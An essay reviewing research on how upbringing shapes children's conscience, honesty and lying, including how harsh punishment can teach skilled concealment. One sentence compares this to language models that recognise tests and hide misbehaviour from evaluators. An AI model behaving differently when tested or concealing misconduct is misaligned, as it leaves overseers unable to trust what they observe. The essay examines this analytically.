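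How hard it is to confirm the improvement depends on what the breeder wants to confirm. It is easy to test whether the average score has fallen by half a standard deviation. With about 64 dogs from the old line and 64 from the new one, the breeder would have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard. But this would only establish a change in the score, and the breeder would still be relying on the threshold model to infer a change in bites.

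Showing directly that fewer than 0.5% of dogs bite takes many more dogs. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no bites among n dogs would be 0.995ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 598, so the breeder needs about 600 dogs with no serious bites to claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. That is more than Guiding Eyes weans in a year, and someone would have to follow the dogs for their whole lives. One bite would raise the requirement to about 950 dogs.

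The improved line in the example would almost certainly fail this test. Its true rate is about 0.53%, slightly above the limit, so the chance that none of 598 dogs bites is about 4%. Even a line with a true rate of 0.1% would have only a 55% chance of passing.

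## How far upbringing shapes conscience and conduct

Guide-dog schools can struggle to tell whether breeding or rearing made a good dog. Parents cannot choose their child's genes, but they pass on their own and then spend years telling the child not to hit, steal or lie, so the same difficulty arises. Most children become honest and kind enough to live among other people. Parents tend to credit the upbringing, though friends and teachers also influence the child, and police discourage theft.

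Parents hope for internalisation, the process by which a child comes to follow a rule for its own sake, even when unwatched. It is hard to observe either what a child does unwatched or why. A boy who leaves the biscuits alone while his mother is upstairs may think it wrong to take them, or he may think she would notice that some were missing.

### From willing compliance to conduct when alone

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has proposed that when a parent and child respond readily to each other and enjoy each other's company, the child becomes willing to go along with what the parent wants, and later follows the parent's rules when the parent isn't there. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) reviews the evidence from three studies of about 100 families each, which together cover the first six years of life.

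The theory depends on a distinction between committed and situational compliance. A child shows committed compliance by taking up a parent's request eagerly, as if it were the child's own idea. Situational compliance lasts only as long as the parent keeps up the pressure. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis that draws much the same distinction, warns that the intention behind a child's compliance can be hard to judge.

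Kochanska's team used small details of behaviour to judge whether a child's compliance was committed or situational. Mothers and children came to a laboratory furnished like a living room, with a shelf of very attractive toys that the mother told the child not to touch. Observers coded the child's behaviour in 30-second segments. If the child looked at the toys and turned away unprompted, or said something like "no touch", they counted the compliance as committed. If the child stopped when the mother stepped in but was soon hovering around the shelf again, they counted it as situational. At the end of the last visit, the mother went into the next room for eight minutes and left the child with the shelf and a dull sorting task. After a minute, a woman the child had never met came in, played with three of the forbidden toys, and left.

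At 22, 33 and 45 months, children's committed compliance over the toys correlated at 0.34 to 0.38 with their restraint when left alone at the same age. At a correlation of 0.38, a child in the top half for committed compliance has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for restraint. Committed compliance predicted later restraint less well, with a correlation of only 0.22 between compliance at 22 months and restraint at 45 months. Children who showed more situational compliance tended to restrain themselves less. Kochanska and Aksan, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, also found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age and that situational compliance did not.

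The team also asked the children to tidy up a large number of toys, first with their mothers and then alone. Children who tidied willingly were mostly no more likely than others to leave the forbidden shelf alone willingly, and willingness in one task mainly predicted unsupervised behaviour in that same task. This is hard to reconcile with the view that conscience is a single disposition. Kochanska and Aksan take a more favourable view of their results as a whole, reporting that children's conduct is consistent across tasks and that measures of conscience typically correlate at between 0.3 and 0.6 from one assessment to the next. But in their statistical model, the traits underlying guilt and conduct explained less than half of the variation in each measure.

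Researchers measured children's guilt by making them think they had broken something valuable. An experimenter handed the child an object, said it was special to her, and asked the child to promise to be careful with it. The researchers had rigged the object, and it soon broke dramatically. Observers looked for averted eyes, bodily tension, confession and apology. A few minutes later, the experimenter returned with an intact copy, presented as the original, repaired, and reassured the child. Children who had a warm and responsive relationship with their mothers in the first two years showed more guilt at preschool age.

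It is less clear why a good relationship should lead to good conduct. Kochanska and Aksan suggest that the child comes to enjoy the mother's company and absorbs her rules while in a good mood. In their data, a responsive early relationship predicted more enjoyment of her company in the third year, which predicted better conduct at about age five, even after they allowed for earlier levels of both. Alternatively, a child who often cooperates may come to think of itself as good and act accordingly. Kochanska tested this idea on 74 children in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* and found support for it only in boys.

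These findings reasonably support Kochanska's path as a description of which children behave well. They are weaker evidence that upbringing caused the good behavior, because the families had volunteered and the mothers had also passed on their genes. A cooperative mother may have a pleasant relationship with her daughter, who may also have inherited her cooperative temperament.

### Fearful and fearless children

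The same treatment can affect two children differently. Most children feel anxious when they do wrong, and in many theories of conscience this anxiety makes them less likely to do it again. Kochanska, in *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, found that gentle discipline promoted conscience in children who had been fearful as toddlers. A quiet "no" may make a fearful child just uncomfortable enough to learn the lesson.

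Gentle discipline may not bother a fearless child. Kochanska and Aksan argue that harsher discipline doesn't solve this, because by the time such a child takes notice, it is also angry and resentful, which undermines internalisation. For these children, a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted conscience instead. A fearless child may follow the rules to preserve a relationship it values. The team found the same pattern when it measured fearfulness by how strongly children's skin conductance reacted to emotional material, so the result does not depend only on observers' impressions of who looked frightened.

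Other studies offer partial support. *Annual Research Review*, a recent survey of work on early conduct problems, describes a study of children with callous-unemotional traits, meaning little guilt and little concern for others. A responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer later conduct problems only in children with high levels of these traits. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* found that parental warmth predicted the growth of conscience over a year, perhaps more strongly in fearless children, though the difference was statistically marginal. Fearfulness is itself an unreliable basis for grouping children, since its correlation from one age to the next in Kochanska's samples never rose much above 0.4.

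If Kochanska is right, parents who succeed notice, perhaps without thinking about it, whether the child cares about being told off, and adjust their approach to suit. They have to read the child to some extent, but only the child's outward reactions.

### Explaining harm and asserting power

*A Narrative Review about Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior in Childhood* summarises the theory of the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who distinguished three ways to discipline a child. Parents can assert power by shouting, threatening or smacking. They can also withdraw love, or explain how the child's action affected someone else, which he called induction. He thought induction worked best because it turns the child's empathy into guilt. A girl who has pushed her brother is upset to see him crying. When her father points out that he is crying because she pushed him, her distress becomes guilt. The next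 time she is about to push someone, she may feel some of that guilt in advance. If her father merely sends her to her room, she learns that pushing is risky when he is around.

The correlations mostly support Hoffman. *Themes and Theories Revisited* reports that in early studies, children whose parents reasoned with them were more helpful to others, while children whose parents relied on commands and force were more aggressive and domineering. Kochanska and Aksan found in two samples that children whose mothers asserted more power behaved worse when unsupervised, and the link held after the researchers controlled for the child's own defiance. The 2025 study *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* linked mothers' power assertion to poorer results on three measures of how well children had accepted their parents' rules, but linked fathers'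 power assertion to poorer results on only one.

In *Maternal Psychological Control and Children's Sociobehavioral Adjustment Problems*, mothers who more often tried to make their children feel guilty had children who were somewhat more aggressive and disruptive (a correlation of 0.19). This need not contradict Hoffman, because telling a child how much she has disappointed her mother is different from telling her that her brother is hurt.

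Neither finding establishes causation, since badly behaved children get more discipline of every kind. *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?* repeated the analysis behind what it described as the strongest causal evidence against spanking, but replaced spanking with other ways parents respond to a difficult child. Grounding the child in 1988 predicted more antisocial behaviour in 1990, and so did sending the child to psychotherapy. The psychotherapy result is much more likely to reflect parents seeking help for children who were already in trouble than therapists making children antisocial.

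### Hartshorne and May's honesty tests

American schools in the early twentieth century taught good character directly. Many used a "Children's Morality Code" of ten laws, including self-control, kindness and truth, according to ASCD's *In Search of Effective Character Education*. Between 1924 and 1929, an institute funded by John D. Rockefeller carried out the Character Education Inquiry, the most thorough study of the subject up to that time. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May led the study and published its results in the three volumes of *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928 to 1930).

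Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested roughly 11,000 schoolchildren by giving them seemingly safe chances to cheat. Asking the children would have revealed little, since children lie and adults are poor at noticing. In one test, the researchers collected pupils' papers and secretly recorded the answers, then returned the papers with a key and let the pupils mark their own. The researchers could then detect any altered answer. Other tests gave children a chance to peep during a puzzle that required closed eyes, exaggerate their results in athletic contests, or keep a coin left in a box. Time's *Cheater Children* reported on one of May's studies, of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. It found that 3% cheated even under close supervision, and that cheaters took advantage when teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

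The average correlation between honesty in one kind of test and honesty in another was only about 0.2. A boy who copied answers in class might report his sports results truthfully. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely a collection of habits tied to particular situations. They also tested moral knowledge, using tests described in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, and found that knowing the rules had little to do with keeping them. Children who belonged to organisations that taught honesty did not behave much more honestly than others. Comparing children who had joined with those who hadn't cannot establish what effect the teaching had, but it offered little evidence that the teaching worked.

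Later researchers thought Hartshorne and May had underrated the general trait. Burton (1963), in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered*, reanalysed their more reliable tests and found a common component behind them that accounted for somewhat over a third of the variation. Others pointed out that a single test is a poor measure of anything. If any two tests correlate at r on average, a total over k tests should correlate with the total over another k similar tests at

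kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.23 and k at 10, this gives 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. A child's average honesty over ten tests is quite a good guide to his average over the next ten, but it correlates at only about 0.42 with what he will do in any one new test. The first figure is somewhat reassuring for an employer choosing a cashier, while the second applies to someone deciding whether to leave a child alone with a purse on one occasion.

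Studies of adults have found something similar. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) starts from the established finding that people who score higher on a trait called honesty-humility cheat less. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain and varied how strongly the circumstances encouraged it. Both personality and circumstances affected cheating, but the effects of personality varied between situations.

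Correlations of this kind can be low even when upbringing has succeeded, because a correlation depends on how children rank against each other. If all parents in a town taught honesty so well that hardly any child ever cheated, the few lapses would be scattered almost at random, and the correlation between tests would be close to zero.

### What twins and adopted children show

Twin studies try to separate genes from homes. Identical twins have essentially the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic differences that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins correlate at r₁ in some trait and fraternal twins at r₂, the simplest model divides the variation into three parts:

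genes = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁

everything else = 1 − r₁

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.6 in aggressiveness and fraternal twins at 0.4. Genes then account for 40% of the variation and the shared environment for 20%. The remaining 40% comes from measurement error and whatever else makes two children in one home different. This calculation assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait, and that the effects of genes add up.

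Rhee and Waldman (2002), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 51 twin and adoption studies and attributed 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes and 16% to the shared environment. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites estimates that genes account for 42% to 68% of the variation in callousness. The shared environment accounts for little or none of the variation in most personality traits after adolescence. Many people have concluded that parents hardly affect what their children are like as adults.

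Adoption studies separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes by looking at parents who raise children they are not genetically related to. One of the most useful, published by Hyde and colleagues in 2016 and summarised in *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion*, followed more than 500 adopted children from the age of 18 months. The researchers observed how warmly the adoptive mothers behaved and how much they praised and encouraged the child. Antisocial behaviour in biological mothers predicted callousness in children they were not raising. But by 27 months, callousness had declined in children whose adoptive mothers used more positive reinforcement, which also weakened the link with the biological mother's behaviour. In a related study of 561 adopted children, fearlessness in biological mothers predicted early fearlessness in their children, which in turn predicted callous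 behaviour. Very positive adoptive parenting again reduced the risk.

These results suggest that parents can partly offset an inherited risk of callousness. But the children were barely two, and a callous two-year-old may just be slow to develop concern for others. It is also hard to tell how much the adoptive mothers were responding to the child. The systematic review *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a study of 316 adoptive families by Elam and colleagues. In that study, low motivation in the birth mother predicted low social motivation in the toddler, which then predicted hostility between the child and the adoptive parents. Hostility in the adoptive parents in turn predicted disruptive behaviour with other children. In a case like this, genes affect behaviour partly by changing how people treat the child.

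### What a small shared environment leaves out

The "shared environment" in these studies covers only the influences that make siblings alike. Parents do not treat their children identically, and even identical treatment may help a fearful child and do nothing for a fearless one. An effect that makes siblings differ counts as part of "everything else", even if it came from parenting. If the effect depends on inherited temperament, it can appear as genetic in the simple model.

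In *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood*, Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of this kind in a cohort of 2,232 British twins. When the twins were five and ten, interviewers asked each mother to talk for five minutes about each child separately. Trained raters scored each mother's warmth and dissatisfaction from the recordings. One mother called her daughter "my ray of sunshine", and another said she wished she had never had hers. Even for identical twins, the mother's affection towards one correlated at only 0.53 with her affection towards the other. When the twins were 18, a different interviewer met each of them and rated their personality.

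Across the whole cohort, affection correlated at 0.26 with later conscientiousness, 0.23 with openness and 0.18 with agreeableness. The associations were smaller between identical twins, but the twin who had received more affection was still, on average, more conscientious, open and agreeable. Neither genes nor a shared home can explain that difference. The differences in extraversion and neuroticism disappeared in the twin comparison. The results for the other three traits held when the researchers controlled for behaviour problems at age five and family support at 18, and when they used ratings by relatives. When they left out families with any evidence of maltreatment, the effect on conscientiousness remained, but the effect on agreeableness halved and was no longer statistically significant. This is the study's most disappointing result for the present question, because agreeableness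 is the closest of the three traits to kindness.

Warmer parenting is also linked to better conduct. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, the identical twin who received more maternal warmth at 10 had fewer symptoms of conduct disorder at 12 (a standardised effect of −0.16) and less disruptive behaviour at 18 (−0.11). The measure and ages match those of Wertz's cohort, so this is probably not independent evidence. In another sample, *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* found that identical twins whose parents treated them differently also differed in callousness, which was linked more consistently to harshness than to warmth. Genes still account for part of the apparent effect of parenting. *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality* (2025) concludes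 that the same genetic factors may contribute both to how adolescents perceive their parents and to their personality problems as adults.

Improving the shared environment could also be useful even if it accounts for a small share of the variation. If it accounts for 16% of the variation in antisocial behaviour, its effects have a standard deviation of √0.16, or 0.4, times that of the behaviour itself. Suppose the 5% of children with the most antisocial behaviour get into serious trouble, which puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If every home's shared environment improved by one standard deviation, average antisocial behaviour would fall by 0.4 standard deviations and about 2% of children would cross the threshold. That would prevent three fifths of the cases of serious trouble, provided that the 16% reflects real causes and that somebody knew what they were and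 how to change them.

A bigger limitation is that twin studies measure the causes of differences between children, so they cannot detect the effect of something all parents do. Nearly every child raised in England learns English, so upbringing explains almost none of the variation in whether English children speak it, even though nobody is born speaking it. Similarly, if nearly all parents stop their toddlers from biting people, a twin study will find no effect of parents on biting in adults, however large the effect really is.

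Few families in these studies are extreme, and adoption agencies exclude homes they think unsuitable. Romanian orphanages under Nicolae Ceaușescu show what can happen far outside the usual range. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-Adult Neurodevelopmental and Mental Health Trajectories After Early Life Deprivation*, followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania. Those who spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Those who stayed longer were much more likely to be inattentive and overactive and to approach strangers indiscriminately. Many of them still had problems as young adults, after years in good homes, though about a fifth had no such problems at any age.

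A trial in Bucharest randomly assigned 136 institutionalised children to foster care or continued institutional care, so doctors or adopters could not pick the healthier babies first. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) reports that boys who had gone to foster homes were less callous at about 12 than boys who had not. The trial found no such benefit for girls. Because of the random assignment, it is still some of the best evidence that care affects conscience.

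### Trials of mentoring, training and character lessons

Trials with children in less desperate circumstances test whether adding something to an ordinary upbringing improves conduct. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, randomly offered German primary-school children from disadvantaged families a mentor, usually a university student, who spent an afternoon a week with the child for about a year. The pair might cook, visit a zoo or just talk. The researchers measured prosociality by how much the children gave away in games with real rewards, how far they trusted others, and what their mothers reported. Two years after the programme ended, children who had been offered a mentor were still more prosocial than those who had not, by enough to close the gap with children from better-off families. The programme did not formally teach generosity, and the analysis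 suggests that the children responded to the mentor's example and attention.

The Montreal trial began in the 1980s with about 250 disruptive kindergarten boys from poor neighbourhoods. From about age seven, a randomly chosen group received two years of training in social skills and self-control at school, while their parents learned to supervise and discipline them more consistently. Algan, Beasley and colleagues (2022) followed the boys to age 39 in *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills and Self-Control Training on Economic and Noneconomic Outcomes*. The trained boys showed more trust and self-control as adolescents, committed fewer crimes as young adults, and earned about 20% more a year as adults. These effects are large for such a small trial, and some may be partly due to chance.

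Fast Track was larger and lasted longer. It screened nearly 10,000 American kindergarten children, picked 891 with the worst behaviour, and randomly assigned their schools to the programme or a control group. Children in the programme received ten years of expensive help, including tutoring, lessons in social skills and training for their parents. *Impact of Early Intervention on Psychopathology, Crime, and Well-Being at Age 25* (Dodge, Bierman and colleagues, 2015) reports that 59% of these children had at least one psychiatric or substance-use problem at 25, compared with 69% of the control group. The children in the programme also had fewer convictions for violent and drug offences.

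School-wide character lessons have done worse. The Social and Character Development Research Consortium (2010), in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development and Reduce Problem Behavior in Elementary School Children*, tested seven programmes in 84 schools, again assigned at random. After up to three years, the programmes had not, on average, improved children's behaviour, social competence or schoolwork. The comparison schools were running character lessons of their own, so the trial mainly shows that these seven programmes did no better than what schools were already doing. A large 2011 meta-analysis of school programmes by Joseph Durlak and colleagues did find an average improvement in conduct of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but about half of its studies had not assigned pupils at random.

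The programmes that succeeded gave individual children sustained attention from particular adults, while those that failed mostly taught lessons to whole classes, much as Hartshorne and May would have predicted. But sustained attention does not always help. The Cambridge-Somerville programme of the 1930s and 1940s, which gave boys counsellors for years, seems to have harmed them. None of these trials measures the effect of upbringing as a whole, because the control children had parents too.

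### Wolves raised by hand and a chimpanzee in the nursery

Each proposed route to conscience depends on something the child already has. Kochanska's gentle discipline requires the child to feel anxious after doing wrong, her alternative route requires the child to enjoy the mother's company, and Hoffman's explanations require the child to mind that a sister is crying. (Critics of the comparison with AI doubt that a neural network has any of these feelings.) Giving a similar upbringing to an animal of another species can help show how much the child contributes.

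In Budapest in the early 2000s, students raised wolf cubs by hand from the first days of life, carrying them around and sleeping beside them. Other students raised dog puppies the same way. Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues (*A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, 2003) taught these wolves and dogs to get food out of a container, then made the task impossible. The dogs soon looked round at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept working at the container. Topál, Gácsi and colleagues (*Attachment to Humans*, 2005) reported that in an unfamiliar room, four-month-old dogs treated their carer differently from a stranger, much as human infants do, but the wolves did not.

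The second result may not hold generally. In *Human-Directed Attachment Behavior in Wolves Suggests Standing Ancestral Variation for Human–Dog Attachment Bonds* (2022), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues gave a similar test to ten hand-raised wolves and twelve dogs at 23 weeks. These wolves clearly preferred the person who had raised them, and her presence calmed them when they were nervous. So upbringing can make a wolf attached to a particular person, though it is much less effective at making wolves friendly to people in general.

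*Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (Salomons, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared 37 wolf puppies, which had lived with people almost constantly since soon after birth, with 44 dog puppies, most of which had stayed with their mothers and littermates. Despite having had less human contact, the dogs were about thirty times as likely to approach an unfamiliar person, and they were better at following a pointing hand to hidden food.

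Upbringing still matters for dogs. A puppy that meets no people in its first few months usually grows up afraid of them. Breeding seems to have made dogs ready to learn from contact that would leave most wolves wary. The Novosibirsk foxes, whose fear starts later, may be similar.

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a female chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and for nine months raised her alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived. They dressed, fed, bathed and cuddled the two alike, and tested both regularly. In *The Ape and the Child* (1933), they report that Gua was at first quicker than Donald to obey simple requests and to manage a spoon and a cup. After a scolding, she would offer a kiss to make up. By the end, Donald understood what people said better than she did, and Gua had never spoken a word. Donald had also learned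 to imitate her bark for food.

So a young chimpanzee raised in a home could learn to obey and to seek forgiveness, but not to talk. It is harder to say whether Gua's good behaviour would have lasted. The Kelloggs sent her back to a primate station in Florida in 1932, and she died the next year, before she was grown. Adult chimpanzees are far stronger than people, and some that grew up as pets have badly injured their owners or visitors.

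## What adults can and cannot tell about the child they are raising

Unlike Gua, Donald Kellogg learned to talk, and a child who can talk can lie. Children can deceive from about the age of three, and they can work out what adults are checking for. As far as anyone knows, no fox in Novosibirsk ever stayed calm to get a good score, but a boy who knows that his father checks the biscuits can take one and rearrange the rest. His father may then ask him about it and trust himself to recognise a lie.

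### Judging a child's word

*Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) describes the usual experiment. A researcher places an exciting toy behind a child's back, tells the child not to turn round, and leaves the room. The researcher then returns and asks whether the child peeked, and most children who peeked deny it. Adults later watch short videos of several children and decide which are telling the truth. In other experiments, children describe an outing that never happened, or cover for an adult who has broken something.

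Gongola and two colleagues pooled 45 such experiments, in which 7,893 adults judged 1,858 children. According to *(In)Accuracy of Adults’ Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, Palo Alto University's summary of the published results, the adults were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They disbelieved 47.5% of the lies and 36.2% of the true statements, so their suspicion was only weak evidence of a lie. If half of all the statements were lies, a statement that an adult disbelieved would have about a 57% chance of being one.

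Adults' confidence barely predicted their accuracy. Gongola reports a correlation of 0.07, which gives an adult in the more confident half about a 52% chance of being in the more accurate half. Professionals such as social workers and police officers were slightly more accurate than other adults, at 56% against 54%. Single experiments vary a good deal around these averages. A popular account from VPM (2009), an American public broadcaster, puts police officers at about 45% and teachers at 60%. *Deceit and facial expression in children* reports that adults classified 66.5% of the videos correctly. The children had to invent whole stories instead of just saying no, but the videos showed only four girls, so the result may depend heavily on those four.

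In Gongola's thesis, adults judging whether a child was lying were right about 60% of the time with children aged three to five, 57% with those aged six to nine, and 52% with older children. These differences were not statistically reliable, and few experiments compared the ages directly.

Asking a follow-up question is a better way to detect a child's lie than watching the child's face. Trum, writing in McGill University's *Reporter*, gives the example of a child who denies peeking at a toy, then guesses that it is a red dog and explains that he saw it. The psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee found in 2002 that most children between three and five named the toy they had just denied looking at. About half of the six- and seven-year-olds pretended not to know, and adults could not tell them from children who had never peeked. The adults had caught the younger children because they knew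 something they could only have learned by looking. Hartshorne and May had caught cheats in a similar way, by keeping a secret record of pupils' answers.

### Parents and their own children

Most of the adults in these experiments had never met the children. Many interviews lasted less than a minute, and the adults had no chance to hear how the child normally talked. Gongola told Live Science (*Adults Usually Can't Catch Kids in a Lie*) that parents or teachers who knew the child might do better.

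It is hard to find out whether parents can tell when their own children are lying. Gongola found only one experiment in which mothers judged their own children, and almost every mother correctly believed her child's true statements. A mother who believed everything her child said would have scored just as well. To know whether the mothers recognized the truth or simply trusted their children, we also need to know how often they believed lies. VPM reports that Talwar has shown parents' belief in their ability to detect their children's lies to be a myth, but that claim goes further than this evidence.

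Parents have advantages over a stranger watching a video. A mother may know that her son was alone in the kitchen, that there were four biscuits at lunchtime, and that he goes quiet when he is in trouble. The first two are useful evidence because they don't depend on his demeanor. But her son has studied her for as long as she has studied him, and he may know which explanations she accepts and which cupboards she never opens.

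### A punitive school and a milder one

Talwar and Lee studied whether harsh treatment makes children more or less honest. They compared three- and four-year-olds at two schools in the same West African neighbourhood, because they could not ethically assign children to be beaten. At the punitive school, teachers hit children with a stick, slapped their heads and pinched them. The other school used milder discipline.

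The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) summarises the study, in which each child played a guessing game and was then left alone with a toy and told not to look at it. Most peeked. When the experimenter came back and asked if they had looked, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with just over half of those from the milder school. Church's University of Florida article for parents gives the shares as 94% and 54%. When the experimenter then asked what the toy might be, the children from the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie.

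Children at the harsher school still peeked at the toy, but they hid it well, at an age when most children who lie about peeking give themselves away at the next question.

This study compared only two schools, so its evidence is weaker than the number of children might suggest. Any other difference between the schools, such as in teachers, lessons or playgrounds, could have affected the lying, and testing more pupils at the same schools would not have helped. Parents had also chosen the schools, so the families may have differed. A related study by Talwar, Carlson and Lee covered 63 slightly older children at two West African private schools whose discipline differed in a similar way. McGill University reports that the parents were largely civil servants, professionals and merchants from one neighbourhood, and that parents at both schools approved of physical punishment to about the same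 extent. This is some reassurance that the families in the first study were also alike. But if they were like these families, some children at the milder school were probably being hit at home, so the study did not compare punished children with unpunished ones.

The children's behavior may also have depended on what they thought the experimenter would do. A child who is used to adults slapping her at school may lie to any adult there but still tell her grandmother the truth.

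A later experiment avoids some of these problems by varying the expected punishment itself. *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) reports on 372 children aged four to eight who were asked about something they had done wrong. Those who first heard that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth were more truthful than those who heard no appeal. Talwar, who led the work, told McGill University that the threat of punishment can make children less likely to tell the truth when someone encourages them to. A threat in one session is much milder than months in a school where teachers use a stick, so the experiment supports the direction of the West African result but provides little evidence of its size.

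A high rate of lying is not in itself a sign of harsh treatment. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, a study of primary-school children, 68 of the 80 children who peeked at the answers to a test-like game lied about it. Those with more rejecting parents lied more, but rejection may be a response to lying as well as a cause of it.

### How punishment can teach concealment

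A simple calculation shows why the harsher school might have more liars. Let C be the punishment for peeking, L the extra punishment for lying about it, and d the chance that the adult sees through the lie. Owning up costs the child C. Lying costs C + L, but only if the adult finds out, so on average it costs d(C + L). A child who cared about nothing except punishment would therefore lie whenever

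d < C / (C + L)

Suppose d is 0.475, the share of lies that adults caught in the pooled experiments, and L is 4. If the punishment for peeking is a mild 2, a child who owns up receives 2 and a child who lies receives 0.475 × 6 = 2.85 on average, so the child is better off owning up. If the punishment for peeking is 10, owning up brings 10 and lying brings an average of 0.475 × 14 = 6.65, so the child is better off lying.

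The school could restore the balance by making L five times larger as well. But part of what keeps a child from lying is her own discomfort about it, or a wish not to disappoint the teacher. These feelings don't grow with the punishment, so they matter less as punishments get heavier. Three-year-olds don't work this out by reasoning, but they can learn from trying both lying and confessing and being hit after one of them.

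The formula also suggests why the punished children lied more skilfully. They were beaten for clumsy lies but not for good ones, so each occasion taught them to lie well. This is perhaps the more worrying half of Talwar and Lee's result, because as d falls, lying becomes the better choice even where punishments are mild.

A parent can easily believe a child is behaving better when the child has only learned to hide the misbehaviour. Suppose a boy hits his sister ten times a week, and his father sees and punishes five of these incidents. A month later, the father sees only one a week. The boy may now hit her twice a week and get caught half the time, or he may still hit her ten times and get caught once. The father cannot tell which from his own count, but he could ask the sister, unless the boy has also learned to frighten her into silence. Developers face a similar problem with language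 models that can recognise a test.

Punishment does not always teach concealment. The boy can reduce his punishment by hitting less or by hiding it better, and a father who watches closely, punishes mildly and explains why hitting hurts makes restraint easier and hiding less useful. Talwar and Lee's comparison concerns severe punishment by people the child may not have liked. Kochanska's work on how conscience develops suggests that a good relationship would change the result.

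### What teenagers choose to tell

By adolescence, children spend much of their time out of their parents' sight. Psychologists used to think that parents kept teenagers out of trouble by monitoring them, but they usually measured monitoring by how much the parents knew. In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, working in Sweden, pointed out that a parent can know where her son was last night without monitoring him, because he told her.

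*Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* summarises a distinction between three sources of parents' knowledge: what the adolescent volunteers, what parents learn by asking, and what they learn through control, meaning rules that stop the adolescent going out without saying where. One questionnaire, described in *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems*, asks adolescents whether they like telling their parents what they did in the evening, how often their parents ask about their free time, and whether they hide a lot about their nights and weekends.

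How much adolescents volunteered was the strongest predictor of how much their parents knew about them. According to *Evidence of Factorial Validity of Parental Knowledge, Control and Solicitation*, this finding changed how psychologists saw the subject, from something parents do to something in which the child takes an active part. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* later reported that disclosure was again the strongest predictor, while rules were also linked to parents' knowledge and asking questions mattered less.

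The measure of disclosure has a weakness, however. *Behavioural characteristics in externalising children with low and elevated risk*, a study of tooth decay that used the questionnaire, explains that researchers later moved two of the measure's five original questions to a separate scale for secrecy. So part of the apparent power of telling parents things came from not hiding things from them. On the original measure, a girl who never mentions her week because it bores her would score much like a girl with something to conceal.

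Parents in the Swedish cohort often overestimated both how much they knew about their children and how much their children told them. Larger overestimates went with anxiety and low mood in girls and with disruptive behaviour in boys, so parents tended to be more mistaken when they had more reason to want accurate knowledge.

The evidence conflicts on whether parents can get their children to tell them more by asking. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* looked at changes within families and found that when parents asked more than usual, their adolescents later told them more, and vice versa. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* found that, across several countries, adolescents who were asked more also told more at the time. But asking did not predict later disclosure once the researchers controlled for earlier disclosure,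 rules, and parents' use of guilt and other psychological pressure. The two studies address slightly different questions. If parents who ask a lot also tend to have good relationships with their children, a comparison between families may mistake the effect of the relationship for an effect of asking, and controlling for other parenting practices may remove that apparent effect. In the Swedish cohort, questioning could make matters worse for adventurous adolescents and those who got on badly with their parents.

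*Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?* makes the most serious criticism of the shift that Stattin and Kerr started. It argues that researchers came to assume, without good theory or evidence, that monitoring can help only by giving parents information. If a boy stays sober because his mother is always awake when he gets home, her waiting up has worked even though she learns nothing from it. The Swedish results on rules are consistent with this, since control helped to prevent criminal behaviour and questioning did not.

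### The parent who trusts and seldom checks

A mother who has a warm relationship with her daughter may believe what she says and hardly ever check. If 95% of what the daughter tells her is true, the mother is right 95% of the time. If she instead judged each statement by her daughter's manner, as accurately as the adults in the pooled experiments did, she would be right only about 63% of the time. She would also accuse an honest daughter of lying in more than a third of their conversations, which would probably discourage the girl from talking to her.

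Trust is therefore a sensible policy, and a warm relationship seems to go with more disclosure. But the mother misses every lie. She is usually right because her daughter is usually honest, and she would feel just as reliable if she couldn't spot lies at all. The missing 5% are also unlikely to be a random sample, since a girl who tells her mother about school, friends and an embarrassing crush may leave out only the older boyfriend. Her mother would then have a detailed and mostly accurate picture of her life, but be wrong about the thing she would most want to know.

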